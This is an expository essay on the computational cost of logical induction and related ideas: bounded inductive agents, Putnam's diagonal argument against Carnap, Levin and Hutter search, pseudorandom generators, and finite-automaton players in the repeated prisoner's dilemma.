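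If the prices take longer than polynomial time to compute, the trader can respond to them only through the formula in its order, so the continuity rule protects the reasoner. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor's price for χ_n approaches 50 cents. If the sentences mention 80 cents instead, the price approaches 80 cents, and the proportion of sentences so far that are true keeps returning to near 80%. The price must therefore keep falling slightly below 80 cents on some days but not others, in a pattern that no efficiently computable trader can profit from.

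Turing's proof that no algorithm solves the halting problem uses a similar construction. A program could compute the price of "this program halts" on day n and then halt only if the price is below 50 cents. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of logical induction by Garrabrant and his co-authors, acknowledges a possible objection to its results on predicting which programs halt. The objection is that the halting problem is hard because of self-reference, not because good predictions are hard to make. The theorem about prices near 50 cents meets this objection, but only for a reasoner whose prices the traders cannot compute.

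### An auction among hypotheses

A logical inductor's running time must therefore exceed every polynomial, but this argument does not determine by how much. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, answer the corresponding question for agents that make decisions instead of posting prices. In each round, the agent chooses one option from a finite list and estimates the reward it will receive. It then receives a reward between 0 and 1, but never learns what rewards the other options would have given.

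A hypothesis is a rule that recommends an option in each round and promises a reward for taking it. An agent is a boundedly rational inductive agent (BRIA) if it meets two conditions. First, its estimates must not exceed its rewards on average in the long run. This condition is weak on its own, because an agent could meet it by always choosing the worst option and estimating the reward correctly. Second, if a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate infinitely often, the agent must have a reason to ignore it. The agent must keep testing the hypothesis by taking the option it recommends, and the hypothesis's record, the total of rewards minus promises over these tests, must fall without limit.

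Oesterheld and colleagues construct a BRIA by holding an auction in each round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises or all its wealth, whichever is less. The agent follows the highest bidder and uses the winning bid as its own estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward.

For example, suppose hypothesis A promises 0.5 and always delivers it, while hypothesis B promises 1 but delivers only 0.2. If B has a wealth of 0.8, it outbids A, pays 0.8 and gets back 0.2. That leaves B with 0.2, so A wins the next round with a bid of 0.5. The auction also gives every hypothesis a small allowance. Without it, the agent would reject B after a single test, but it would also reject a good hypothesis that began with bad luck. Whenever the allowance raises B's wealth above 0.5, B wins again, fails again and loses most of its wealth. Each test lowers B's record by 0.8, so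 the record falls without limit, as the definition requires.

Each hypothesis must receive an unlimited allowance over time, but the total allowance per round must shrink towards zero, because the allowances limit how much the agent can overestimate its rewards. One suitable scheme gives hypothesis i an allowance of 1/(t · i^2) in each round t after round i. After a million rounds, the allowances total less than 24, so the agent has overestimated its rewards by less than 0.000024 per round on average. But the allowance for hypothesis 10 takes about 10^44 rounds to add up to 1.

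### The time a BRIA needs

Oesterheld and colleagues show that a BRIA can consider all hypotheses that take O(g(t)) steps in round t while itself taking O(g(t) · q(t)) steps. Here g must grow at least as fast as log t, and q can be any function that grows without limit, however slowly, as long as it can be computed in O(g(t)) steps. The result holds for every sequence of options and rewards, but it requires an algorithm that lists the hypotheses, like the one LIA uses to list traders as machines with clocks.

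The agent needs the extra factor q because it must eventually consider infinitely many hypotheses, so the number it runs in each round has to keep growing. The hypotheses also have different constant factors, so one may take 5 · g(t) steps and another 1,000,000 · g(t). The agent can postpone the slow hypotheses arbitrarily long, provided that it eventually admits each one.

Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that O(g(t)) steps are not enough. If the agent ran that fast, a hypothesis could simulate the agent, recommend an option the agent would not choose, and promise a reward of 1. The hypothesis would outpromise the agent infinitely often, but the agent would never test it on those promises.

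This proof assumes that in infinitely many rounds the agent has at least two options and estimates a reward below 1. If the agent has only one option, the contrary hypothesis cannot recommend a different one. If the agent estimates a reward of 1, no hypothesis can promise more. An agent can keep estimating 1 only if its rewards also average 1, so the assumption excludes only cases in which the agent has nothing to decide or is already doing as well as possible.

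Self-reference causes much less trouble when a hypothesis cannot avoid being tested. In one of the paper's examples, the first option always pays 0.5, and the second pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option and 0 otherwise. A logically omniscient agent would know its own choice and then prefer the other option, which is a contradiction. A hypothesis can recommend the second option and promise 1, but the reward is 0 whenever the agent tests it, so a BRIA learns to take the 0.5 almost all the time. The contrary hypothesis avoids failing its tests only because it can predict which option the agent will choose, which takes as much time as the agent uses.

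### Polynomial and barely superpolynomial agents

If all the hypotheses take cubic time, the agent can run in O(t^3 · log t) steps, which is less than t^4 for large t and therefore polynomial. An agent that covers all polynomial-time hypotheses cannot run in polynomial time. If it took at most t^k steps for some k, the contrary hypothesis would also take polynomial time, and the agent would have to cover it. No single function g describes the whole class of polynomial-time hypotheses, but Oesterheld and colleagues note that their results extend to such classes.

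The agent's running time need not exceed polynomial time by much. In round t it can run only a few hypotheses, each for at most about t^e steps, where the exponent e grows very slowly with t. For example, e = log2 log2 t is enough. This exponent reaches 5 only when t is 2^32, or about 4.3 billion. Until then the agent takes fewer than t^5 steps per round, so timing it could not distinguish it from a polynomial-time agent. The exponent reaches 6 at t = 2^64 and 10 at t = 2^1024, a number with 309 digits.

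The agent is still infeasible. In round 65,536 it takes as many as 2^64 steps, about 1.8 × 10^19, and in round 2^32 it takes about 1.5 × 10^48. A modest excess over polynomial time also delays learning, because the agent cannot run a hypothesis that takes t^6 steps until round 2^64, however good its recommendations are. A faster-growing exponent would let the agent run the hypothesis sooner but require more steps in every later round.

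The diagonal argument gives an equally weak lower bound for logical inductors, since a runtime can exceed every polynomial by only this little. LIA takes far longer for reasons other than self-reference.

### Putnam's argument against Carnap

In 1963 Hilary Putnam used a diagonal argument against Rudolf Carnap's programme for inductive logic, which sought a formal rule that would give the probability of a prediction from the evidence so far. Putnam thought that a good rule should be computable, and that if events follow a computable pattern, the rule should eventually give each next event a probability above 1/2. His argument showed that no rule can meet both demands.

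In a simplified version of the argument, someone draws red and blue balls, and a computable rule gives the probability that the next ball is red. The next ball is blue if the rule gives red a probability above 1/2, and red otherwise. The colours then follow a computable pattern, since anyone can run the rule to find the next colour. Yet the rule never gives the actual colour a probability above 1/2.

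The argument also works with time limits. If the rule takes about n^2 steps to predict the nth ball, running it once for each ball gives the colours of the first n balls in about n^3 steps. So for any polynomial-time rule, there is a polynomial-time pattern that defeats it. Putnam's demands conflict because they put the rule and the patterns in the same class. Giving the rule more computing power than the patterns can avoid the conflict. Ray Solomonoff's universal predictor, from 1964, succeeds on every computable pattern but is not computable. Logical induction also gives the reasoner more power than its opponents, but it needs less power overall, with a computable reasoner and polynomial-time traders.

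In *Complexity-Theoretic Inductive Inference*, Hirahara and Nanashima construct an efficient counterpart of Solomonoff's predictor for sequences that randomised machines can generate efficiently. Their result depends on an assumption about time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string within a time limit. By Putnam's argument, their predictor must be able to take more time than the machines whose sequences it predicts. It can still be efficient, because its running time may only be a polynomial of higher degree.

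### Sequences that no fast bettor can beat

In the early 1990s Jack Lutz developed a theory of randomness in which bettors have limited computing time. A bettor starts with $1 and stakes any part of its money on the next bit of a sequence, at even odds and without borrowing. A sequence is random for polynomial-time bettors if none of them can make its money grow without limit. If a machine can compute the nth bit in time polynomial in n, a polynomial-time bettor can also compute each bit, stake everything on it, and double its money every time. A sequence that is random for all polynomial-time bettors must therefore take superpolynomial time to compute.

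Such sequences exist, and their construction resembles LIA. It pools the bettors with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and chooses each bit so that the pool's total fortune doesn't rise. This is always possible, because at even odds the pool cannot gain on both outcomes. The pool never has more than $1, so a bettor with weight 1/8 never has more than $8. If new bettors are added slowly, the sequence can be computed in only slightly more than polynomial time, just as a BRIA can put off hypotheses that take a lot of computation. If the bettors are limited to cubic time, polynomial time is enough.

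In Lutz's setting the odds are fixed and the bettors' opponent chooses the outcomes, whereas in logical induction the reasoner chooses the prices and mathematics usually fixes the outcomes. The two settings overlap for χ_n, because the reasoner's price also determines whether the sentence is true.

Oesterheld and colleagues use an older and weaker definition of randomness. A sequence of payoffs is random if nobody with a given amount of computing time can pick out, in advance, infinitely many rounds whose average payoff differs from the expected one. Suppose one option pays the 2^t-th binary digit of π in round t. These digits seem to be 0 and 1 equally often, with no discernible pattern. If they are random in this sense, a BRIA learns to earn at least 0.5 per round on average. It also learns to prefer a guaranteed payment when that payment is more than 0.5.

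The digits have to be random even for a machine with as much time as the agent, which has more time than the hypotheses. This is because the agent chooses when to test each hypothesis. Suppose a hypothesis recommends betting on π and promises 0.49. If the agent could compute the digits, it could test this hypothesis only when the digit was 0. The hypothesis's record would then fall by 0.49 with each test, and the agent would have a formal justification for ignoring good advice. A theorist who gives the agent more computing power than the hypotheses therefore needs to check what the agent can do with the extra power.

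### Generators with and without a secret

Cryptography seems to be a counterexample to the rule that the winner has to compute more. A pseudorandom generator turns a short random string into a much longer one that certain tests cannot distinguish from coin tosses. In the early 1980s Manuel Blum, Silvio Micali and Andrew Yao developed generators that run in some fixed polynomial time, such as n^2, and whose output is meant to pass every polynomial-time test, including tests that take n^10 steps. Their security depends on unproved assumptions, such as that factoring is hard on average.

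The generator can be faster than the tests because the tester doesn't know the seed. Anyone who knew the seed could run the generator and compare the outputs. A 256-bit seed has about 10^77 possible values, far too many to try.

Noam Nisan and Avi Wigderson introduced a different kind of generator in 1988, to remove randomness from algorithms. Its seed is so short that one can run a randomised algorithm once for each seed, using the generator's output in place of random bits, and take the majority answer. Generators of this kind underlie Impagliazzo and Wigderson's result that P = BPP under a plausible assumption. A 30-bit seed has only about a billion values, so a tester with enough time could list all the outputs and check whether a given string was among them. The generator must therefore take longer to run than the tests it fools.

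The reasoner in logical induction is like a Nisan-Wigderson generator with no seed. Its program is fixed, and one of the traders on the list contains a copy. Its prices can be unpredictable to the traders only if computing them takes longer than the traders are allowed to run.

She might do better if she adjusted each price slightly by a private coin toss, because no trader could then be sure in advance which side of 50 cents the price would fall on. Oesterheld and colleagues discuss such randomisation for decision makers. They accept that artificial agents can almost always randomise in practice, but they don't want a theory of rational choice to depend on it.

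An agent that does not randomise can lose every round of matching pennies. It receives 1 if its coin shows the same side as its opponent's and 0 otherwise, so an opponent with enough computing power to predict its choice always wins. A BRIA may settle for an estimate of 0 in this game, because every hypothesis that predicts a higher reward fails its tests. An agent that tossed its coin privately would average 0.5. In games generally, a BRIA is guaranteed only an average reward of at least the most it could secure by always making the same choice, which is 0 in matching pennies.

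Oesterheld and colleagues have another reason not to demand randomisation. Agents that randomise are usually judged by how well they minimise regret, the difference between the reward they earned and what an alternative would have given. In a problem they construct, the rewards depend on how likely the agent is to choose the first option. Always choosing it earns 0.75 per round, but the second option would then have given 1, so the regret is 0.25. Always choosing the second option has no regret but earns only 0.25, so an agent that minimises regret would give up two thirds of its reward.

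Private coins would presumably not make a polynomial-time logical inductor possible either. They hide the reasoner's own prices but don't help her answer other questions. A market that takes n^3 steps still has to price sentences about the results of calculations that take n^5 steps, and a trader with enough time can do these calculations and bet on the results.

### The charge of inconsistency

A critic can use these results to challenge the theory if its defenders justify the limit on traders by saying that nobody could carry out a superpolynomial strategy. The reasoner herself has to carry out a superpolynomial computation, so either no feasible reasoner is a logical inductor, or such computations are feasible and there is no reason to exclude traders that perform them.

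The criterion doesn't require the reasoner to belong to the class of strategies she must withstand, so there is no formal contradiction in her computing more than they do. Scott Garrabrant calls the choice of polynomial time "rather arbitrary" in *logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes*. The diagonal argument shows that the reasoner needs the extra computing power, because nothing under the traders' polynomial-time limit could satisfy the criterion. A critic who insists on equal limits is making the same pair of demands that Putnam showed to be incompatible.

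A theorist could also answer the critic by limiting the hypotheses to cubic time, so that a BRIA that takes O(t^3 · log t) steps runs in polynomial time too. But then the Cobham-Edmonds thesis no longer explains the choice of hypotheses, since strategies that take t^4 steps are also feasible by that thesis. A theorist who uses the thesis to decide which strategies the agent must withstand has to include all the polynomial-time ones, and an agent that withstands them all is infeasible by the same thesis.

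The charge therefore succeeds against one motivation for the theory. Garrabrant and colleagues want a good reasoner to be safe from Dutch books "in practice", and in practice her opponents may have computers as good as hers. Suppose she needs a whole day in a large data centre to compute her prices. A rival with a slightly faster data centre can finish the same computation before she posts them and win at least 50 cents on each χ_n. The criterion protects her only from bettors who have substantially less computing time than she does, which is reasonable to ask of someone who has thought about a question for longer than they have.

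Some researchers have tried to put the reasoner and the traders under the same limit. The inductor in *bounded oracle induction* uses a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that can be asked whether an algorithm outputs 1 with probability greater than p, even if that algorithm can itself consult the oracle. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, which prevents sentences like χ_n from producing a contradiction. As *Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles* explains, every algorithm in a chain of such questions must obey the same time limit, so no algorithm can gain extra time by asking about a slower one.

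With such an oracle, the reasoner can think about opponents as powerful as herself. But an algorithm can query the oracle in a few steps even when the answer might take the whole time limit to compute. An actual machine running this reasoner would have to do the oracle's work as well.

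## What an extremely slow ideal procedure can establish

Self-reference forces a logical inductor to take more than polynomial time, but that argument alone doesn't rule out a very small excess. LIA, the algorithm Garrabrant and colleagues use to prove that logical inductors exist, is far slower because it relies on exhaustive search. On day n it takes the orders of the first n traders on its list. A subroutine called Budgeter cuts each order down to fit a budget, TradingFirm merges the results into a single order, and MarketMaker looks for prices at which the merged order gains almost nothing.

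### How LIA sets its prices

Without budgets, a reckless trader could lose so much that the pool never profited, even if another trader in it exploited the market. Budgeter takes a trader and a budget, and values the trader's past trades in every world that was plausible on each earlier day. If the trader had lost its whole budget in any of them, Budgeter cancels all its further orders. Otherwise it shrinks today's order, if necessary, so that the trader cannot lose more than it has left in any plausible world. Suppose the budget is $5 and, in some plausible world, the trader has already lost $3 and would lose another $4 on today's order. It has $2 left in that world, so Budgeter halves the order. As Fletcher notes in *Existence Proof of Logical Inductor* (2017), a trader that would have stayed within its budget anyway trades exactly as before.

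A world labels infinitely many sentences true or false, but a trader's worth depends only on the sentences it has bet on. If it has bet on 100 distinct sentences, there are 2^100 ways to label them, or about 1.3 × 10^30. A machine that checked 10^18 of these a second would need about 40,000 years. Many of the labellings contradict theorems that the deductive process has released, but finding them requires a further search through all the ways to label the basic sentences in those theorems. In practice a SAT solver could often shorten that search, but Garrabrant and colleagues only needed a search that ends.

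No general method can determine in advance how large a budget a trader needs, so TradingFirm includes a copy of each trader for every whole-dollar budget. The kth trader on the list joins on day k, and its copy with a budget of b dollars gets a weight of 2^(−k−b). These weights limit the total losses of the pool of copies to $2. Suppose the tenth trader always keeps its losses below $5 and makes a million dollars. Its $5 copy has a weight of 2^(−15), so it adds about $30 to the pool, and the other copies can take away at most $2. If the trader's profits grow without limit, so do the pool's. Prices that keep the pool from exploiting the market therefore keep every efficiently computable trader from doing so.

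To show that such prices exist, we can adjust a list of prices by raising each one by the number of shares the pool would buy, or lowering it by the number it would sell, but never going above $1 or below $0. Since the pool's orders change continuously with prices, a theorem of Brouwer's guarantees that some list of prices stays the same under this rule. If the pool buys 0.6 − x shares of a sentence at price x, the stable price is 60 cents, at which the pool doesn't trade. If it buys half a share at any price, the stable price is $1. At stable prices, the pool buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, so it cannot profit in any world.

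A machine may be unable to write stable prices exactly as fractions, so MarketMaker accepts any list of fractions at which the pool gains at most 2^(−n) dollars in every world on day n. The pool's gains over all days then stay below $1. MarketMaker finds such a list by trying one after another. With 100 sentences and prices in steps of a tenth of a cent, there are about 10^300 lists, and MarketMaker may have to check each one against 2^100 labellings. Lloyd estimated the number of operations in the history of the universe at only 10^120. The steps may also be too coarse, because the limit on the pool's gain on day 20 is about a ten-thousandth of a cent.

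*Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) describes the search as a brute-force run through all fractions in order of denominator, called a Farey enumeration. This makes little difference to the count, because there are 1,001 fractions from 0 to 1 with denominators up to 57, the same as the number of prices in steps of a tenth of a cent. Mathematicians know better ways to approximate stable points, but none that always takes polynomial time.

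Garrabrant and colleagues call LIA's running time "underspecified", because it depends on the order in which one lists the traders and the fractions. If the first million traders on the list never traded, the pool would place no orders for the first million days. LIA would price every sentence at zero during that time with hardly any work, and it would still be a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their account of reasoning as "ultimately impractical" and do not intend it as a working program.

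### No timetable for theorems

In any logical inductor, the price of a theorem approaches $1. Someone relying on the prices would need to know roughly when a theorem's price will be close to $1, but Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no algorithm can compute such a time for every theorem. This holds for all logical inductors, however fast they are.

Suppose there were such an algorithm. Given a sentence and a margin, such as one cent, it returns a day. If the sentence is a theorem, its price stays within that margin of $1 from that day on. We could then find out whether any given sentence is provable by running two searches side by side. One looks for a proof. The other tries smaller margins and later days, looking for a price that is further from $1 than the margin on or after the day returned for that margin.

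If the sentence is a theorem, the search for a proof succeeds and the search for a bad day never ends. If it is not a theorem, non-dogmatism implies that its price settles below $1, perhaps at 97 cents. The price must then violate the one-cent margin on some day after the date the algorithm gave, and the second search will find that day. Exactly one search ends in each case, so we would always learn whether the sentence is provable. Logicians have known since the 1930s that no algorithm can determine this for every sentence of arithmetic.

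Provability induction has no general bound either, even though it concerns prices on the day a sentence first comes up. A program can write the same sentence every day, so a general bound for sequences of theorems would also give one for single theorems.

Someone who ignored prices and waited for proofs would face the same difficulty, since no algorithm can compute from a theorem how long its shortest proof might be. So the result doesn't make logical induction worse than proof search, but it does limit what we can get from the theory in return for the computation it requires. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) points out that the theory provides no effective estimates of how much computation a reasoner will need for various tasks, and suggests improving this. An estimate that covers all theorems is impossible, though the proof doesn't rule out estimates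 for restricted classes of sentences. Garrabrant and colleagues expect a trade-off between how long an inductor takes to compute its prices and how many days the prices take to settle, but leave its size as an open problem.

### Ruining the 23rd day

"Logical Induction" proves that any market that differs from a logical inductor on only finitely many days is also a logical inductor. For example, a logical inductor remains one if we set all its prices on the 23rd day to zero.

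The proof starts from a trader that exploits the altered market and builds one that exploits the original. Suppose the two markets agree from day N onwards. If the new trader places the same orders as the old one from then on, it pays the same prices, and what happened before day N changes its worth by at most a fixed amount. But an order can refer to old prices. For example, a trader might buy a number of shares each day equal to the price of some sentence on day 1. The new trader therefore stores the altered market's prices from before day N and uses them wherever the old trader's orders refer to those days. Only finitely many prices are involved, so the new trader is still efficiently computable.

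A finite record of prices therefore cannot show whether a reasoner satisfies the criterion. She can set absurd prices for any finite number of days and still satisfy it. She can also follow LIA exactly for 30,000 days, about a human lifetime, and then fail it by pricing every sentence at 50 cents forever after.

LIA itself does offer a guarantee about particular days. In every plausible world its pool is less than $1 ahead, and the other traders' losses can offset at most $2 of any one trader's gains. So if the kth trader keeps its losses below b dollars, it can never be more than 3 · 2^(k+b) dollars ahead. For the tenth trader, with losses kept below $5, the limit is $98,304. If that trader makes 50 cents a day, LIA's prices have to stop it within 196,608 days, or about 540 years. For the hundredth trader, with the same limit on losses, the bound is about 10^32 dollars. These bounds are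 useful only for traders very near the top of the list.

### Universal search and its relatives

LIA belongs to a family of procedures that compete with every program of some kind by running them all. The oldest is universal search, which Leonid Levin described in 1973. It applies to inversion problems, such as factoring, in which one looks for an input that makes a known, easily computed function produce a given output.

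Universal search runs all programs side by side and checks everything they output. An l-bit program gets about 2^(−l) of the total time, so if one such program finds and checks the answer in t steps, universal search finds an answer in about 2^l · t steps. The factor 2^l, which is 2^100 for a 100-bit program, does not depend on the size of the input. O-notation omits such constant factors, so in O-notation universal search is as fast as the best program for the problem.

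If factoring has a polynomial-time algorithm, then universal search already factors in polynomial time, and Bob can use it in the factoring game today without discovering anything. But a serious factoring program might well be 10,000 bits long, and universal search would then take about 10^3010 times as long to run as that program.

Marcus Hutter found a way to avoid the multiplicative factor, which he described in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*. His algorithm also handles problems whose answers are hard to check, such as deciding who wins from a given position in chess on an n × n board. It starts with any program that solves the problem, however slowly, and searches through formal proofs for other programs that provably give the same answers within a provable time limit. Meanwhile it runs the program with the best limit found so far. For any such program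 p with time limit t(x) on input x, *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) gives the total time as proportional to

5 · t(x) + d · (the time needed to compute t(x)) + c,

where d and c depend on p but not on x. Hutter has to restrict the comparison to provable time limits because some problems have no fastest algorithm. Manuel Blum proved in the 1960s that for certain problems one can always replace a program with a much faster one, without end.

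The large number is now in c, which includes the time needed to find the right proof and grows exponentially with the length of that proof. If c is 2^1000 and p takes n^2 steps, the proof search takes most of the time until inputs exceed 10^150 symbols.

Hutter's AIXItl applies the same approach to an agent acting in an unknown environment. It considers all programs of at most l bits that take at most t steps per move. Each program recommends an action and estimates the reward to come. AIXItl keeps only the programs for which it finds a proof of limited length that they never overestimate their reward, then follows the one with the highest estimate. A BRIA's auction works similarly, but it judges hypotheses by testing them. AIXItl takes about 2^l · t steps per move, so with l = 100 the factor is again 2^100.

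By this measure LIA is much worse than universal search. If we list the traders by program length, those with 100-bit programs come at around position 2^100, so each joins the pool at around day 2^100 with a weight below 2^(−2^100), whereas universal search gives a 100-bit program a 2^(−100) share of its time. LIA could use larger weights, since the proof only requires positive weights and a finite total for the pool's possible losses. But to include all the 100-bit traders, it would still have to run about 2^100 of them.

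Universal search makes "optimal up to a constant" less impressive, because it lets a programmer achieve this kind of optimality for every inversion problem at once without understanding any of them. Garrabrant and colleagues make a similar concession about LIA. When discussing how scientists come up with new theories, they write that logical inductors find theirs "by sheer brute force".

### Reasons to study a procedure nobody can run

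One defence of such procedures is that they prove a standard consistent. Philosophers and logicians have proposed many requirements for reasoning about mathematics, such as that the probabilities be computable, obey the laws of probability in the limit, and avoid 0 and 1 unless there is a proof or refutation. Requirements that look reasonable individually may be impossible to meet together, as Putnam showed in Carnap's case. In 2013 Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved that a method Hutter and others had proposed for assigning probabilities to sentences has no computable approximation. If an algorithm provably meets a set of requirements, a computable reasoner can meet them all together. LIA meets the logical induction criterion, which implies versions of the three requirements above, so those versions are consistent.

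This argument is sound, and LIA's slowness doesn't weaken it, because none of its premises is about running time. For the same reason, the argument doesn't show that a feasible reasoner could meet the requirements.

A defender can also separate the criterion from the algorithm. Garrabrant and colleagues derive their theorems about logical inductors from the criterion alone, so the theorems hold for any market that satisfies it, and a faster algorithm might satisfy it too. LIA's slowness would then be no objection to the criterion. Similarly, alphabetising 20 names by trying every possible order could mean checking about 2.4 × 10^18 orders, but that is no reason to change the definition of alphabetical order.

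The comparison fits the search through 10^300 lists of prices, which is a feature of LIA, not of the criterion. It fits less well with the superpolynomial running time and the lack of a timetable for theorems, which all logical inductors share. Alphabetical order is also easy to check, but nobody could confirm from a market's prices that it was a logical inductor.

Garrabrant and colleagues also hope that their theory will guide the design of practical methods. They compare it with Solomonoff's predictor, which also can't be run in practice. Solomonoff's approach was to consult many experts, reward accurate predictions and penalise complexity. This approach is now common in statistics and machine learning, where it often works well. Logical induction adds experts that don't have to predict anything. For example, a trader can exploit a price difference between φ and "not not φ" without using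 the meaning of φ. If Solomonoff's impractical theory led to useful methods, logical induction may too.

The premise about Solomonoff is the weak point, because practical methods that resemble his predictor may have other origins. Boosting, one of the best-known ways to combine predictors, came from the question in computational learning theory of whether a method that does slightly better than guessing can be turned into an accurate one.

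There is also little sign yet that logical induction is having this effect. One programmer has written LIA in Python, with a small worked example, to teach people how it works. But ten years after the theory appeared, nobody seems to have published a practical approximation of logical induction with results on nontrivial mathematical questions.

A more modest use of the theory needs no approximation. Many models in economics and game theory assume logically omniscient agents, whose reasoning no computer could carry out even with unlimited time. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest replacing them with logical inductors, which, unlike omniscient agents, can be unsure whether the 87,653rd digit of π is 7. Their running time doesn't matter here, because a theorist can prove theorems about the model without running the agent's program. However, the criterion constrains only the agent's long-run behavior,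 so if the model contains a single decision on a particular day, the agent's beliefs on that day could be anything.

### Whether the criterion gives advice

A critic can object that a standard of good reasoning ought to help people reason, and that a standard no agent can meet or approach gives no advice. The critic has to show that agents can't even approach the standard, because a standard nobody can meet can still give advice. Nobody plays perfect chess, but a player can come closer to it by making fewer losing moves, and this gives her a reason to prefer some moves to others.

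The logical induction criterion gives no such reason, because a market either satisfies it or doesn't, and changing its prices on finitely many days makes no difference. A reasoner who improves her prices every day for the next thousand years comes no closer to satisfying it. So the objection succeeds against the criterion taken by itself.

The proofs are more helpful, because each describes a trader that profits from a particular mistake. A reasoner who remembers the trader from the proof of limit coherence, for example, can check that her prices for two incompatible sentences add up to her price for "one or the other", and correct them if they don't. More generally, she can look for simple strategies that would profit from her prices, and adjust the prices until those strategies fail. This advice is practical, since she could test ten strategies in an afternoon. But it rests on the old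 Dutch book argument, and she could accept it without having a view on the class of all polynomial-time traders.

A theorist could turn this advice into a graded standard by choosing a finite list of traders, their budgets and a final day, and measuring how much the traders win by then. LIA's limit of 3 · 2^(k+b) dollars is a bound of this kind. Such a standard would apply to actual reasoners, though its results would depend heavily on which traders she listed.

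The logical induction algorithm (LIA) would still not tell a reasoner which questions to think about, which matters to anyone with limited time. Someone who wants to know whether Goldbach's conjecture is true (whether every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) will concentrate on statements that might help to prove or refute it. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that LIA does nothing like this and that there is "no obvious mechanism for steering its deliberations". LIA works on whatever sentences its traders bet on, which depends on the order in which the traders are listed.

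## Polynomial-time players in games and choices

Limiting players' computing power can change what game theory predicts they will do. The standard example is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets nothing.

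A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only her own strategy. If the players know that there will be n rounds, every Nash equilibrium has them defect in every round. In the last round, defecting earns a player one point more, whatever the other does. Both therefore defect in that round, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning, called backward induction, leads back to the first round. Neyman, in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*, contrasts this conclusion with experiments, in which people do cooperate to some extent.

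The standard theory also lets players use any strategy. A strategy must specify a move for each of the 2^n − 1 sequences of moves the opponent might have made so far, so there are 2^(2^n − 1) strategies. For a game of ten rounds, that is about 10^308.

### Players that cannot count the rounds

In the 1980s Abraham Neyman and Ariel Rubinstein began to study players that are finite automata. A finite automaton has a list of states, each with a move attached. After each round it goes to a next state that depends only on its current state and the opponent's last move. Its size is its number of states. "Tit for tat", which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's previous move, needs only two states. So does the unforgiving strategy, which cooperates until the opponent defects and then defects forever.

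In a game of n rounds, automata with fewer than n states can cooperate throughout. Suppose your opponent plays the unforgiving strategy. Your best reply is to cooperate until the last round and then defect, but this takes n states. While the opponent keeps cooperating, an automaton that returns to an earlier state repeats what it did before, so it needs a new state for every round it counts. With at most n − 1 states, it must defect by round n − 1 or not at all. Defecting in round n − 1 earns 4 + 1 = 5 points over the last two rounds, while cooperating earns 6, and defecting earlier loses more points. Two unforgiving players, who cooperate in every round, are therefore in equilibrium.

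### Filling the opponent's memory

Automata with n or more states can count the rounds, but players can still cooperate in equilibrium. According to Halpern's *Computer Science and Game Theory*, Neyman proved in 1985 that if both players have between n^(1/k) and n^k states, there is an equilibrium in which each averages more than 3 − 1/k points per round. The range for any k lies inside the range for a larger k, so for long games the theorem gives averages as close to 3 as one likes.

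Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis later showed that limiting one player is enough. According to Halpern, if one player has fewer than 2^(cn) states in a game of n rounds, where c = ε/(12(1 + ε)) and n is large enough, there is an equilibrium in which each player averages more than 3 − ε per round. With ε = 0.1, the limit is about 6 × 10^22 states for 10,000 rounds. For 1,000 rounds it is about 190, which is too few to count the rounds anyway. If both players have at least 2^(n−1) states, the only equilibrium is to defect in every round.

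*On Complexity as Bounded Rationality* outlines how players can stop a large automaton from using its spare memory to count rounds. They first make each other memorise something, which fills that memory. Then they cooperate, and from time to time each proves that it still remembers. If one fails, the other defects for the rest of the game.

Suppose a game has 1,000 rounds and each player is an automaton with 100,000 states. The players start by exchanging random "business cards", each one of 1,000 possible sequences of moves. They then repeat a 100-round cycle, mostly cooperating but reciting the other's card once per cycle. To store any of the 1,000 cards and track its place in the cycle, an automaton needs 1,000 × 100 states, which is all it has. To defect in the last round after one particular card, it would also have to distinguish the final cycle from the earlier ones. This takes about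 900 more states, which it can free only by giving up the ability to store nine other cards.

Such an automaton gains 1 point if it receives the card it has prepared for, which happens once in 1,000 games. In nine games out of 1,000, it receives a card it has forgotten, fails the first recital, and loses about 2 points a round for 900 rounds. On average, it gains 0.001 points and loses about 16 per game.

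The scheme depends on knowing the size of the opponent's memory, because an automaton with many spare states could both recite its card and count. *Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma* objects that such cooperation works by using up the machine's memory with a complicated pattern, and that the pattern breaks down when there is noise. If the other player misreads one move of a recital, it will defect for the rest of the game.

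### How much larger an automaton must be to win

Automata also show when extra computing power helps in a zero-sum game. In repeated matching pennies, the winner of each round gains one point and the loser loses one. A player with n states can choose a random sequence of n moves before the game and repeat it. Her opponent has m states and wants to predict her moves.

The opponent starts each repetition in one of its m states, and that state determines how it plays the next n rounds. The chance that play from a given state does noticeably better than break even against a random sequence shrinks exponentially with n. The larger player therefore gains almost nothing in the long run unless m grows exponentially with n, according to a theorem by Elchanan Ben-Porath that Neyman presents.

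With somewhat more than 2^n states, the opponent can win nearly every round in the long run. It guesses the smaller automaton's next n moves and when that automaton will return to an earlier state. For n = 20, each attempt has about a 1 in 21 million chance of success, but the opponent has enough states to keep trying, and after one success it can predict every later move.

A polynomial advantage in size is useless in matching pennies because the smaller player has a secret, which is the sequence she drew. In logical induction, by contrast, a trader with only slightly more computing time than the market uses can exploit it. The results on automata also give a reason to distinguish growth rates that doesn't depend on any thesis about feasibility, but they don't put the boundary at polynomials. *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata* gives a general theorem that yields cooperation in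 the prisoner's dilemma as a special case. The theorem holds for any bound on the size of one of the automata that is "polynomial or subexponential" in the number of rounds, including n^(log n).

### Polynomial time and the last round

Limiting a player to polynomially many states is much stricter than limiting her to polynomial time. In a game of n rounds, an automaton with n^3 states can store 3 · log2 n bits, which is about 30 bits when n is 1,000. A polynomial-time player can store all 1,000 of her opponent's moves and also count the rounds.

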